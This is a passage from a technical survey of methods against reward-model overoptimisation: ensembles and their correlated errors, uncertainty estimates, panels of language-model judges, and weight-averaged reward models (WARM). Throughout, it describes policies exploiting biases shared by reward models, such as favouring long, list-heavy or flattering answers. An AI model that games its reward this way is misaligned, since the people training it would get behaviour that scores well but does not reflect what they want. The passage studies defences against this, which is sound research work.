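For k members whose errors each have variance σ² and an average pairwise correlation of ρ, the variance formula from the previous section follows from adding up all the variances and covariances and dividing by k². The sum contains k variances of σ² and k(k − 1) covariances that average ρσ². Afrin and Shihab divide σ² by this result to get an effective number of members:

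k_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1) · ρ)

The mean of k correlated models has the same error variance as the mean of k_eff independent ones. Survey statisticians have used the formula for k_eff since the 1960s to correct for similarity among the people in a sample.

| Correlation between members' errors | 2 members | 5 members | 10 members | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 5 | 10 | none |
| 0.25 | 1.60 | 2.50 | 3.08 | 4 |
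| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.67 | 1.82 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 1.14 | 1.25 | 1.29 | 1.33 |

When the correlation between members' errors is 0.5, an ensemble of five is equivalent to about 1.67 independent models, and an ensemble of ten to about 1.82. Halving the correlation to 0.25 makes five members equivalent to 2.5 independent models, which is more than any number of members can reach at 0.5. This supports using pretrain ensembles, which are meant to make the members' errors less alike.

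*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) derives the same ceiling for the accuracy of a combined reward. By its formula, five independent models that are each 84% accurate have a combined accuracy of 99%. With a correlation of 0.5 between the models, combined accuracy is only 90%, and adding more models can never raise it above 92%.

### Disagreement reveals only individual errors

A simple model of correlated errors splits each one into two parts:

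error of model i = c + uᵢ

Here c is the shared error, which is the same for every member, and uᵢ is the individual error. Both vary from answer to answer, average zero and are independent of each other. Averaging the scores leaves c untouched and shrinks the variance of the individual part by a factor of k. Afrin and Shihab compare this with disagreement, which they define as the average squared distance of the members' scores from their mean. It is the same quantity that the variance penalty subtracts. The shared error moves every score and the mean by the same amount, so it drops out:

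variance of the mean's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/k

average disagreement = Var(u) · (k − 1)/k

The error variance of the ensemble's average and the disagreement among its members add up to Var(c) + Var(u), the error variance of a single model. Disagreement therefore equals the part of a single model's error variance that averaging removes.

Suppose two ensembles each contain five models, and every model has an error variance of 1. In the first ensemble, 0.9 of that variance is shared and 0.1 is individual, so the average disagreement is 0.08 and the variance of the mean's error is 0.92. In the second, 0.1 is shared and 0.9 is individual, so the average disagreement is 0.72 and the variance of the mean's error is 0.28. A developer who took agreement as a sign of reliability would choose the first ensemble, even though its mean is less reliable.

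Disagreement can also rise for a harmless reason. If the members add different constants to all their scores for a prompt, the formula above gains an extra term, but this does not change which answer has the highest mean.

The proof by Afrin and Shihab that scores alone cannot reveal a shared error takes only one line. Write each score as true quality q plus the model's error eᵢ. Now take any quantity h that varies from answer to answer and averages zero, add it to the quality and subtract it from every error:

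(q + h) + (eᵢ − h) = q + eᵢ

If every reward model in an ensemble scores longer answers higher, people may really value length, or all the models may overrate it. The scores are the same in both cases. The median, the minimum, the variance penalty and any set of learned weights use only the scores, so none of them can distinguish the two.

### What best-of-n does with the remaining error

Selection favours answers whose errors happen to be high, so even a small remaining error grows in importance with n. The previous section's bound on the winner's expected overrating, √(2v log n) with v the variance of the mean's error, has a short derivation. For any positive number t, the largest of n errors z₁ to zₙ is at most

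(1/t) · log( exp(t·z₁) + … + exp(t·zₙ) )

Because the bound assumes tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, the average of each exp(t·z) is at most exp(t²v/2). The expected maximum is then at most (log n)/t + t·v/2. That sum is smallest at t = √(2 log n / v), where it equals √(2v log n).

With 64 answers per prompt, the bound takes these values:

| Reward models | Variance of the mean's error | Bound on the winner's expected overrating |
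|---|---|---|
| One model | σ² | 2.88σ |
| Five, independent errors | 0.2σ² | 1.29σ |
| Five, correlation of 0.5 | 0.6σ² | 2.23σ |
| Unlimited number, correlation of 0.5 | 0.5σ² | 2.04σ |

At a correlation of 0.5, even an unlimited number of models cuts the bound by less than a third.

Overrating matters to users only if it leads to a worse choice. The chosen answer's combined score is at least as high as that of the truly best answer, so the loss in quality cannot exceed the difference between the errors in their scores. Afrin and Shihab use this to show that the expected loss is at most twice the bound on overrating. They checked both bounds in simulations with normally distributed errors and 120 combinations of ensemble size, correlation and number of answers. Overrating of the chosen answer reached at most 56% of its bound, and the loss in quality reached at most 12% of its bound. The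 formulas are therefore more useful for comparing ensembles than for predicting the actual loss in quality.

They also hold more reliably for best-of-n than for reinforcement learning. Afrin and Shihab extend them to searches that use earlier scores to propose new answers, but only if the errors still average zero and have light tails after every step. A policy in training can violate this condition by moving towards answers that the reward models overrate.

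### Tests with real reward models

Afrin and Shihab tested five public reward models, three based on DeBERTa, one on Gemma and one on Mistral. They had a small language model write 32 answers to each of 320 school mathematics problems and checked the answers against the known solutions. They set aside 120 problems for the final test.

Choosing answers by the mean of all five scores gave a right answer on 10.0% of the test problems, compared with 7.5% for the best single model, which the researchers had picked using other problems. Using the minimum score or penalising disagreement between the scores gave 10.8%. None of these results differs from the mean score's result by a statistically reliable amount. Across all the models, an ensemble of five beat the average single model by 2.8 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8).

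These rates are low partly because the language model rarely solved a problem. At least one of the 32 answers was right on about 37% of the test problems, and the ensemble found a right answer on just over a quarter of those problems. A test on one type of problem with so few right answers cannot show which combining rule is best in general.

In a separate test, Afrin and Shihab measured errors against a sixth reward model, based on Llama and kept out of the ensembles. Moving from one model to four reduced how much the winning answer was overrated by 33% with one answer-writing model and 46% with another, but reduced the loss in quality by only 10% and 16%. The four models came from three families but were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones.

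That last figure depends on the reference. If the Llama-based model makes mistakes of its own, each one appears as an error of the same size in every member of the ensemble, so it looks like a shared error. Suppose five models have an error variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.5, and the reference adds independent noise with a variance of 0.5. The measured variance is then 1.5 and the measured covariance 1, so the correlation appears to be 0.67, and the five models seem to be worth 1.36 independent ones instead of 1.67. But if the reference shares the ensemble's bias towards long answers, that bias cancels out of the measurement and the ensemble looks better than it is.

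Using two references can remove the noise. If each error is measured against both, noise that is independent in the two references averages out of the covariance between the two sets of measurements. In a simulation where the true variance was 0.625, a single noisy reference gave estimates as high as 1.63, while two gave 0.62.

Independent references are hard to find outside the simulation. Afrin and Shihab compared two reward models from different families as possible references. The models' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where they tended to rank answers in opposite orders. The researchers also derived a guarantee that assumes nothing about the shape of the error distribution. With 80 pairs of answers, it was too loose to be informative in any of the 855 settings they tried, and they estimate that a useful version would require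 about 100,000 pairs.

### What a very large ensemble approaches

In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) extend the argument from scores to the policy. They treat each ensemble member as an independent draw from all the reward models that a given training procedure could produce. Let r̄ be the average score over all of those possible models. They prove that if a policy exactly solves the KL-penalised objective for the mean score of k members, its true quality approaches that of a policy trained on r̄ as k grows. The expected gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√k.

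If r̄ equals the true reward, a large enough ensemble leads to the ideal policy. If the training procedure has a bias, r̄ contains it, and a larger ensemble brings the policy closer to the biased result. Quadrupling the number of members halves the bound on the gap to r̄ but doesn't change the gap between r̄ and the true reward. Suppose every model from a procedure overrates answers with lists by half a point, and the KL penalty has a weight of 0.2. Then, whatever the size of the ensemble, the optimal policy makes those answers exp(0.5/0.2), or about 12, times too likely relative to answers scored correctly.

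The proof has two steps. Averaging k independent draws brings the score close to r̄, with a typical error proportional to 1/√k. A second result shows that similar rewards lead to policies of similar quality. For any two rewards r and s,

difference in true quality ≤ C · SD(r*) · ‖r − s‖

where r* is the true reward, SD(r*) is its standard deviation and ‖r − s‖ is the root-mean-square difference between the two rewards, both taken over answers from the initial policy. The constant C is at most exp(2B/λ)/λ, where B is the largest absolute reward and λ the weight of the KL penalty. With B = 1 and λ = 0.2 this is about 110,000, so the theorem does not tell a developer how many members are enough.

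Monteiro Paes and colleagues did not run experiments on ensembles. Their result also assumes perfect optimisation, whereas the policies they trained with PPO and GRPO earned well below the highest reward possible at their KL divergence. Even so, the theorem shows that a developer can change r̄ by using a different base model or different preference data, but not by running the same procedure more times.

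### Finding a shared error

Changing the base model can expose biases that come from pretraining. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, examined ten leading reward models, each based on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. They scored every entry in each model's vocabulary as a one-word reply to questions such as what is the greatest thing ever. The Llama-based models gave relatively high ranks to words about individual achievement, such as "success", and the Gemma-based ones to words about relationships, such as "love".

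To rule out differences in preference data, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models on both base models with identical data and settings. With 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed early but stopped closing about a third of the way through training. In further runs, roughly 100,000 pairs were needed to largely remove the gap. Reward models based on Alibaba's Qwen models still differed from the other two after that much data.

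The members of an ensemble built only on Gemma would share this preference, so their agreement would hide it. Adding Llama-based members would produce disagreement and show that the preference data had not determined the answer. It would not show which members were right, and a question about the greatest thing ever may have no right answer. One-word replies are very different from the answers that reward models usually score, but the differences between the models are still evidence that reward training does not erase a base model's leanings.

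Models with different origins do not necessarily make independent errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that nine language models from seven families, used as judges, were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar problem with multiple-choice legal questions. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model reached 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but identifying which one required the answer key. These models were answering questions or judging text directly, so the figures do not apply exactly to reward models. Training on the same preference data is an additional source of shared errors in reward models, even when their base models differ.

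An outside check can measure shared errors directly. A program can compare the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or run tests on code. Afrin and Shihab looked at mathematics problems for which at least one of eight candidate answers was right. An ensemble of DeBERTa-based reward models ranked a right answer first on 62% of them, while two reward models outside the ensemble did so on 73% and 66%. Agreement among the ensemble's members could not have revealed how often they were wrong. The same approach failed on a set of programming tasks because none of the candidate programs passed its tests, so there was no way to tell good selections from bad ones.

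Most questions that people ask a chatbot have no such test. Developers can instead ask people to judge the optimised policy's answers, where shared errors have their effect. These judgements have biases too, and annotators who like long answers will approve of a policy that has learned to write them. Developers can look for warning signs with less effort by comparing the policy's answers with the preference data on simple statistics, such as length or the share of answers that use lists, as Eisenstein and colleagues did. This requires no measure of quality, but it can detect only the habits that someone has thought to count.

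## Cheaper ensembles, uncertainty estimates and panels of judges

Instead of training a full ensemble, developers can share most of the network among its members, or train a single reward model to output an uncertainty along with its score. They can then penalise or discard the answers with the most uncertain scores. These designs save memory and training time, but it is less clear that the uncertainty is high where the reward model is wrong.

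### Several reward heads on one network

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, built an ensemble of ten reward models from Gemma-2B-it, an open language model with 2 billion parameters. One full reward model takes 9.34 GB on disk, so ten separate models would need about 90 GB. They instead trained one full model until its loss fell to 0.3, attached nine more reward heads, froze the shared network and continued training only the heads. Each head has 2,048 weights, so the whole ensemble still takes about 9.3 GB. Training the full model took 51 hours on four A40 processors, and training the heads took another 7. One pass through the network produces all ten scores, with their mean used as the reward and their variance as the uncertainty estimate.

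The ten heads gave different scores to the same benchmark answers, with a variance that averaged more than 4. The score gap between the chosen and rejected answers also varied from head to head, so constant offsets between heads were not the only cause of the differences.

This disagreement is hard to interpret. All ten heads use the same 2,048 features, so none can respond to a property of the answer that those features do not capture. The Bradley–Terry loss of a linear head on fixed features is also convex, so it has no separate minima for different heads to reach. With enough data and training, the heads would end up with nearly the same weights. Part of their disagreement therefore depends on their initial weights and how early training stopped.

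*RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods by researchers at ETH Zurich, includes an ensemble of 20 small two-layer heads on a frozen network. An optional loss term penalises each head for moving away from its own random initial weights. Where the preference pairs provide little information about a weight, the heads stay near their different starting values and disagree, but they move closer together where the pairs provide enough information to outweigh the penalty.

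Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, trained three linear heads together with the shared network and used the lowest of the three scores as the reward. They ran PPO against a single 1.3-billion-parameter reward model, a full ensemble of three such models, and the three-headed version, and scored the results with a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model. PPO overoptimised the single model, while the two ensembles reached similar gold scores. The three-headed model needed one pass over the preference data, compared with three for each full model. But the members of the full ensemble also shared a pretrained model, so the experiment does not show that extra heads can replace a pretrain ensemble.

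Banerjee and colleagues did not subtract their uncertainty from the reward. They used it to set the price of moving away from the initial policy π₀:

maximise the average of r(x, y) − σ²(x, y) · log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

Here σ² is the variance across the ten heads. The more the heads disagree about an answer, the larger the policy's penalty for making that answer more likely. The researchers trained 80 GPT-2 policies this way and 80 with ordinary PPO, then scored them with a larger reward model. Among the ordinary policies, 29% did worse than the starting model, compared with 5% of the variance-aware ones. The average scores did not differ significantly. However, the ordinary runs used a fixed weight of 1 in place of σ², and the variances on benchmark answers were mostly above 3. The variance-aware runs therefore probably had a stronger penalty overall, and a uniformly stronger penalty might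 have had a similar effect.

### LoRA adapters

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) trains small additions to the weight matrices of a frozen network:

W′ = W + (α/r) · B · A

If W is a d × d matrix, then B is d × r and A is r × d, where the rank r is small. The factor α scales the addition. With d = 4,096 and r = 16, W has 16.8 million entries, while B and A together have about 131,000, less than 1% as many.

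In a LoRA ensemble, each member has its own adapters and its own reward head. The adapters change the network's internal features, so members can differ both in the features they compute and in how they weight them. But each member needs its own pass over every answer, so the method saves memory and training compute but doesn't make scoring much faster. *RewardUQ* uses eight members with rank-16 adapters and takes the standard deviation of their scores as the uncertainty. Zhai and colleagues had already used LoRA ensembles in reinforcement learning in 2023, with a penalty on uncertain rewards.

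Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, measured how much diversity is lost when members share most of their training. They studied language models that predict text, not reward models. They defined an ensemble's spread as the improvement that comes from combining its members:

loss of the ensemble = average loss of its members − spread

Members that shared the first half of their training had about 63% less spread than members trained separately from the start. According to the researchers' fitted formula, sharing the first 90% reduces the spread by about 82%. LoRA reduced it further. Among pairs that separated after 62.5% of training, those that continued with LoRA had a quarter to a half of the spread of those that continued training all their parameters. Combined with the fitted formula, this implies that the LoRA pairs had only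 about 8 to 15% of the spread of independent models.

These percentages may not carry over to reward models, which learn a new task with newly initialised heads. But the percentages do fit Eisenstein and colleagues' finding that pretrain ensembles choose better answers than fine-tune ensembles.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tried to restore diversity among their language models by rewarding ensemble members for disagreeing. The spread between members increased at every model size, but the members also became worse, which cancelled most of the gain in the ensemble's loss. If reward models behave the same way, such an ensemble would show more uncertainty mainly because its members had become less accurate.

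### Uncertainty from one reward model

Dropout sets a random selection of a network's internal features to zero during training, and developers normally switch it off afterwards. If they leave it on while scoring, repeated scores of the same answer differ, and their standard deviation can serve as an uncertainty estimate. *RewardUQ* applies this method to the implicit reward from direct preference optimisation. It places dropout just before the final layer, so all 20 random masks can share one pass through the rest of the network. The developer chooses the share of features to drop, and a higher share generally produces more spread from the same training data. The standard deviation therefore needs calibration before it can set the size of a penalty.

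A Laplace approximation requires no repeated scoring. It treats the weights of a linear reward head as uncertain and approximates their distribution, given the training data, with a normal distribution centred on the fitted weights. If z is the list of features that the network computes for an answer, the uncertainty is

u = √( zᵀ H⁻¹ z ), where H = λI + Σ (z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ

The sum runs over the preference pairs, z⁺ and z⁻ are the features of the chosen and rejected answers, I is the identity matrix, and λ sets the strength of the prior assumption that the weights are small. If there is a single feature, it differs by 1 within each of 99 training pairs, and λ = 1, then H is 100 and an answer with a feature value of 1 has an uncertainty of 0.1. If the feature had never differed within a pair, H would be 1 and the uncertainty would be ten times as high.

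The ETH researchers used this simplified form. The full form gives more weight to pairs that are hard for the model to rank. In the simplified form, swapping the chosen and rejected answers in any pair leaves H unchanged, so for a given set of features the uncertainty does not depend on the labels. It can show that the training pairs rarely varied a feature, but not that annotators disagreed about it or consistently overrated it.

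Developers can turn any of these uncertainty estimates, u, into a cautious reward by replacing the predicted reward, r, with the lower end of an interval, r − βu. *RewardUQ* sets β to 2 for the small heads and dropout, and to 0.5 for the Laplace method.

### Reward models that output a distribution

Another approach is to train the reward model to output a mean and a standard deviation. The standard deviation mainly reflects noise in the labels, whereas disagreement between models reflects what the data left undetermined. Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, built a model of this kind, called URM. It learns from numerical ratings of attributes such as helpfulness and coherence. With μ for the predicted mean, s for the standard deviation and R for an annotator's rating, the loss for each attribute is, up to a constant,

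log s + (R − μ)² / (2s²)

A large s reduces the penalty for a wrong prediction but raises the first term. The best value of s is the typical distance between the ratings and the prediction.

Lou and colleagues also tried drawing a random score from the predicted distribution and penalising its squared distance from R. On average that loss is (R − μ)² + s², so training pushes the uncertainty s towards zero. This version was still more accurate. Starting from one existing reward model, it scored 92.9 on RewardBench, a standard set of answer pairs, compared with 91.7 for the version with the more useful uncertainty estimates. The researchers used the less accurate version wherever they needed an uncertainty estimate.

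For a single URM, the uncertainty is the sum of the attributes' variances. Lou and colleagues also trained an ensemble of three URMs and measured its uncertainty as the largest gap between any two members' rewards. They mostly used uncertainty as a filter. When building preference pairs to train a policy, they kept the half with lower uncertainty. In PPO, they penalised answers whose uncertainty exceeded a threshold.

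The Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model (PURM) learns from ordinary preference pairs and needs no ratings. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, replaced the Bradley–Terry probability with an average over possible reward gaps:

P(first answer beats second) = average of σ(z), with z drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ₁ − μ₂ and variance s₁² + s₂²

In this formula σ is again the logistic function. If the means differ by 1 and both standard deviations are zero, the probability is 0.73, as in the ordinary model. If both standard deviations are 1, it falls to about 0.68. When the annotator chose the answer with the lower mean, the extra uncertainty lowers the loss from 1.31 to about 1.14. Training therefore raises s on pairs the model ranks wrongly and lowers it on pairs it ranks correctly.

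Sun and colleagues define an answer's uncertainty, u, as the average overlap between its reward distribution and those of other answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, rather than using s directly. The final reward is μ − 10u. Two distributions with standard deviations of 1 have an overlap of 1 if their means are equal, but only 0.14 if their means are 4 points apart. An answer that the model greatly overrates can therefore overlap less with the others and receive a smaller penalty than an ordinary answer. PURM nevertheless delayed overoptimisation in the researchers' own reinforcement-learning runs.

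### How well uncertainty tracks error

In an early test, Gleave and Irving found only a weak link between disagreement and error. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that this may be because the task, summarising text, was narrow, and that disagreement could be more useful for varied instructions. They did not test this explanation directly.

*RewardUQ* compares four methods under common conditions: small heads, LoRA, dropout and Laplace. The researchers trained on three preference datasets of about 62,000 to 273,000 pairs each and tested on RewardBench. They started from general Qwen3 language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and from versions with up to 8 billion parameters that another team had already trained as reward models on 26 million pairs. They ran LoRA and dropout only on models with up to 4 billion parameters because these methods need a lot of compute.

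The choice and size of the base model mattered most. The small heads and the Laplace method, which both leave the base model frozen, did much better on top of an existing reward model than on general language models, where they fell behind LoRA and dropout, which can adapt the features. The Laplace method ranked highest in most settings, but the small heads beat it on one of the three datasets.

The predicted probabilities were reasonably well calibrated. The average gap between predicted and observed preference rates was typically below 0.10. The intervals were also evaluated by how far the observed rates fell outside them, and this error was typically below 0.04. A reward model can do well on the second measure simply by giving very wide intervals, so the researchers also ranked the methods with a score that rewards confident correct predictions and penalises confident wrong ones. A prediction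 counts as confident if the intervals of the two answers do not overlap. With a for accuracy, and C and W for the shares of all pairs that are confidently correct and confidently wrong, the score is

C / (a + 0.2(1 − a)) − W / ((1 − a) + 0.2a)

This score does not always favour the more informative uncertainty. Suppose two models are both 80% accurate. The first is confident on 44% of pairs and both confident and right on 40%, which gives it a score of 0.37. The second scores higher, at 0.40, even though it is confident on every pair and its uncertainty therefore carries no information. The ETH researchers reduced this problem by limiting calibration errors when they chose settings, but a high rank may still reflect accuracy more than useful uncertainty. The researchers also left out reinforcement learning, so their results apply to an audit distribution and not to the answers of an optimised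 policy.

More targeted tests suggest that some uncertainties do respond to noise and unfamiliar material:

- Lou and colleagues found higher uncertainty on arithmetic problems, which they used as unfamiliar data. On 2,000 held-out prompts, accuracy rose as they discarded the most uncertain answers.
- Sun and colleagues reversed a growing share of their training labels. PURM's uncertainty rose until half the labels were reversed, then fell as the reversed preference became the consistent one. It was also higher on mathematical, legal, Chinese and Japanese texts than on ordinary chat. The disagreement within an ensemble of five reward models showed neither pattern clearly.
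- Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimated the error of language models by comparing them with a larger one. At the larger sizes they studied, the spread among separately trained models predicted this error better than a single model's own uncertainty about the next word.

The comparison by Sun and colleagues may be unfair to ensembles. If the five models were trained without a centring penalty, arbitrary constants in their scores would have added to their disagreement and could have hidden a real pattern.

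In the label-reversal test, PURM became more certain of the wrong preference once most labels were wrong. If annotators consistently favour long or flattering answers, the labels contain little noise, so a distributional reward model can learn that bias with high confidence. Similarly, the earlier proof showed that disagreement within an ensemble cannot reveal an error that all its members share.

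### Panels of judges with rubrics

Developers can also replace the trained reward model with a general language model that acts as a judge. The judge rates each answer against a rubric, a list of criteria written for the particular prompt. Since many such models are already available, developers can combine judges from different companies without training any of them, but they then have to pay to run several large models on every answer.

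In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) first measured how much the choice of a single judge matters. They used GRPO to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on medical questions with each of five judges, keeping the rubrics the same. The starting model scored 0.257 on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, and the trained models scored between 0.296 and 0.339.

They then combined pairs of judges in two ways. The first gives more weight to the more confident judge. From the probabilities that a judge assigned to each rating from 1 to 5, they calculated the average rating E and the variance V, then weighted the judge by 1/(1 + V). Suppose one judge puts 90% on a rating of 4 and 10% on 5, so its E is 4.1 and its weight is 0.92. Another is split evenly between 2 and 4, so its E is 3 and its weight is 0.5. The combined rating is 3.7, which is slightly closer to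 the confident judge's rating than the plain average of 3.55 is.

The second method filters out answers whose two ratings differ by more than a set share of the scale. Each such answer's reward is replaced with the average reward of the remaining answers to the same prompt. GRPO learns from differences from that average, so the answer no longer affects training. For medicine, the limit was 30% of the scale, or 1.2 points. The two judges in the example differ by 1.1 points, so their answer would not be filtered out.

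| Judges used in training | How the ratings were combined | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-flash-lite | single judge | 0.296 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | single judge | 0.338 |
| GPT-4o-mini | single judge | 0.339 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | plain average | 0.307 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | plain average, filter | 0.347 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini | plain average, filter | 0.295 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini | weighted by confidence | 0.330 |
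| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini | weighted by confidence, filter | 0.364 |

A plain average of Gemini and DeepSeek did worse than DeepSeek alone. The best combination used both confidence and the filter, and led on all seven HealthBench themes. Liu and colleagues consider the filter the more important of the two. But with DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, using the filter with a plain average gave a lower score than either judge alone, so filtering is not enough by itself.

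The filter's effect was also erratic. In a test on 1,000 HealthBench prompts with Gemini and DeepSeek, the score was 0.314 without a filter, 0.330 when the filter removed 5% of answers, and 0.273 when it removed only 2%. These jumps could come from chance differences between training runs, because the HealthBench confidence intervals cover only variation among test prompts. The researchers also chose the 30% limit using prompts from the benchmark itself. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, they trained each version five times. The best pair scored 0.412 and the best single judge 0.406, but the difference was not significant.

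GPT-4o-mini both helped train the best policy and graded the HealthBench answers, which could have inflated the result. When the researchers regraded the answers with a model from another family, the ranking stayed similar and the same combination came first.

Training with several of the judges made the policy's answers longer. Before training, about 4% of answers reached a limit of 4,000 characters. After training, the share was 16% with Gemini as the judge, 43% with GPT-4o-mini, 76% with DeepSeek and 97% with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. Adding a length penalty to the GPT-4o-mini run cut the share to 0.2% without lowering the HealthBench score. A filter based on disagreement between two judges would not have the same effect if both give longer answers higher scores.

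Liu and colleagues warn that their method reduces the biases of individual judges but not those that the judges share. The filter can also discard a correct warning. If only one of the two judges detects dangerous medical advice, their ratings may differ enough for the filter to remove the answer, and the policy then learns nothing from the mistake.

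## Averaging the weights of several reward models

Weight averaging, or merging, combines several trained reward models into a single network that takes no more compute to run than one of them. *Model soups* (2022) showed that averaging the weights of several fine-tuned versions of a network can improve accuracy without adding compute at inference. Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to reward models in *WARM* (weight averaged reward models), which is the standard version of this defence.

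### How WARM works

The method has four steps:

1. Fine-tune a pretrained language model on examples of good answers, and save several checkpoints along the way.
2. Attach a reward head and train it alone, with the rest of the network frozen.
3. Train several reward models on the same preference pairs with the usual Bradley–Terry loss. They all start with the head from step 2, but they can start from different checkpoints and use different learning rates, dropout rates and data orders.
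4. Average each parameter across the trained models.

With φ₁ to φ_M for the parameters of the M reward models, the merged model has parameters

φ̄ = (1/M) Σ φᵢ

In their main experiments, Ramé and colleagues trained ten reward models for 10,000 steps each. The models differed in their starting checkpoint (taken after 8,000, 10,000 or 12,000 steps of fine-tuning), learning rate (0.00001 to 0.0001) and dropout rate (5 or 10%). They ranked the ten models by accuracy on a separate set of answer pairs, then merged the best two, the best six or all ten.

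Training therefore takes as much compute as training an ensemble of the same size, although the runs can be done in parallel. The researchers also tried averaging checkpoints from a single reward-training run, which needs less compute, but this improved accuracy less because early checkpoints were too inaccurate and late ones were too similar to one another.

### Why the models need a shared base

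Two networks can compute the same function with their parameters in a different order, and averaging them can then destroy what both have learned. Take a tiny network with two hidden units:

r(x) = 1 · max(0, 1·x) − 1 · max(0, −1·x)

The network outputs x for every input x. Its two hidden units have input weights of 1 and −1 and output weights of 1 and −1. Swapping the units reverses the order of both lists of weights but leaves the function unchanged. If we average the weights of the original and swapped networks, every weight becomes zero, and so does every score.

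Models fine-tuned from the same pretrained network usually avoid this problem, because fine-tuning moves the parameters only a short way and the hidden units keep their roles. Researchers call the resulting property linear mode connectivity. For two reward models and any mixing weight t between 0 and 1, it means that

accuracy of (1 − t)·φ₁ + t·φ₂ ≥ (1 − t) · accuracy of φ₁ + t · accuracy of φ₂

If the two models are 75% and 77% accurate, for example, the halfway mixture must be at least 76% accurate. The property does not guarantee that the mixture beats the better model. It is also an empirical regularity, and it fails for networks trained from scratch, even if they start from the same random parameters.

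Ramé and colleagues confirmed it for reward models on 92,000 pairs of summaries. Training the reward head first helps, because a randomly initialised head would distort the network's features early in training and make the runs diverge. The learning rates and dropout rates must also stay within a mild range, since averaging gains little when the runs are too similar and may not work at all when they are too different.

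This requirement rules out ensembles whose members come from separate pretraining runs, the kind that did best in experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues. WARM can start its members from different checkpoints, but they all share the same pretraining. Ramé and colleagues acknowledge this as a disadvantage compared with averaging scores, which works for models of any architecture or origin.

### Why a merged model scores like an ensemble

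When the trained models lie close together, the merged model gives nearly the same score as the average of their separate scores. Let δᵢ = φᵢ − φ̄ be the distance of model i from the merged parameters. For a given prompt and answer, a Taylor expansion around φ̄ gives

r(φᵢ) ≈ r(φ̄) + g · δᵢ + ½ δᵢᵀ H δᵢ

where g is the gradient of the score with respect to the parameters and H is the matrix of its second derivatives, both taken at φ̄. The distances δᵢ add up to zero, so the gradient term disappears when we average over the models:

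(1/M) Σ r(φᵢ) ≈ r(φ̄) + (1/2M) Σ δᵢᵀ H δᵢ

The left side is the ensemble's mean score and r(φ̄) is the merged model's score. They differ only by a term that grows with the square of the distances.

Suppose a score is the product of two parameters, a and b. One model has a = 1.1 and b = 0.9, and another has a = 0.9 and b = 1.1. Both give a score of 0.99, while averaging their parameters gives a merged model with a = b = 1 and a score of 1. If the parameters are 1.5 and 0.5 instead, the separate models each score 0.75 and the merged model still scores 1. The gap between the merged and separate scores is then 25 times as large, although the models' parameters are only five times as far apart.

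Ramé and colleagues tested pairs of reward models and found that merging the models and averaging their scores gave closely matching accuracy at every mixing weight, though all the accuracies fell in a narrow range, from about 75.8 to 76.5%. *Merge and Guide* (2025) reports a similar match for value models, which steer a language model while it writes an answer. In tests that traded off helpfulness against harmlessness, a merged value model achieved nearly the same results as an ensemble of separate ones.

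### Where merging and score averaging differ

The second-order term does not always vanish, and Ramé and colleagues argue that it favours merging. They use a simplified model in which an answer consists of unrelated features and each training run either learns a feature or misses it. When a run learns a feature, its hidden layers extract the feature and its reward head gives it weight.

Let p be the share of runs that learn a certain feature. Averaging the scores gives the feature a weight of p. Merging the weights averages the hidden layers and the reward heads separately. This multiplies the feature's strength by p in each, so its weight in the final score is p².

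| Runs that learned the feature | Weight after averaging scores | Weight after merging |
|---|---|---|
| 6 of 6 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 of 6 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 1 of 6 | 0.17 | 0.03 |

In this model, the gap p − p² is exactly the second-order term from the Taylor expansion. It is zero for features that every run learns. In a network with L layers, the weight would be pᴸ, which would downweight rarer features even more.

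A network can fit a mislabelled preference pair only by picking up on some accidental detail of the two answers, and different runs may pick up on different details. Merging their weights should then suppress these details and keep what the runs have in common. According to the researchers, it should also make the score less sensitive to small changes in an answer, which would make reinforcement learning more stable.

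To test the argument, they swapped 25% of the training labels at random and trained new reward models. They then compared merging two of these models with averaging the two models' scores. The merged models agreed with the swapped labels less often, so they had memorised fewer errors. They were slightly less accurate on the correctly labelled training pairs, about as accurate or better on held-out pairs of the same kind, and more accurate on summaries written by other language models. The largest differences were about 6 percentage points on the swapped labels and about 2 points on the other models' summaries.

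These results match the predicted pattern, but most of the memorisation remained. In one example, accuracy on the swapped labels stayed between about 45 and 49% whether the researchers merged the models or averaged their scores. Accuracy on held-out pairs was about 77%, so a model that had memorised nothing would have agreed with only about 23% of the swapped labels. Merging more than two models might remove more of the memorisation.

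The simplified model also leaves out that real training runs learn the same feature to different degrees. The experiment shows that merging helped, but not that squaring p was the reason.

### Results on summarisation

Ramé and colleagues tested WARM on summaries of Reddit posts, using Google's PaLM language models. The training data came from a collection of 123,000 posts. A large PaLM model produced the preference labels by comparing pairs of summaries. The reward models were much smaller. The researchers measured success with further comparisons by the labelling model and with a control reward model, which was larger than the ones being tested and had been pretrained separately.

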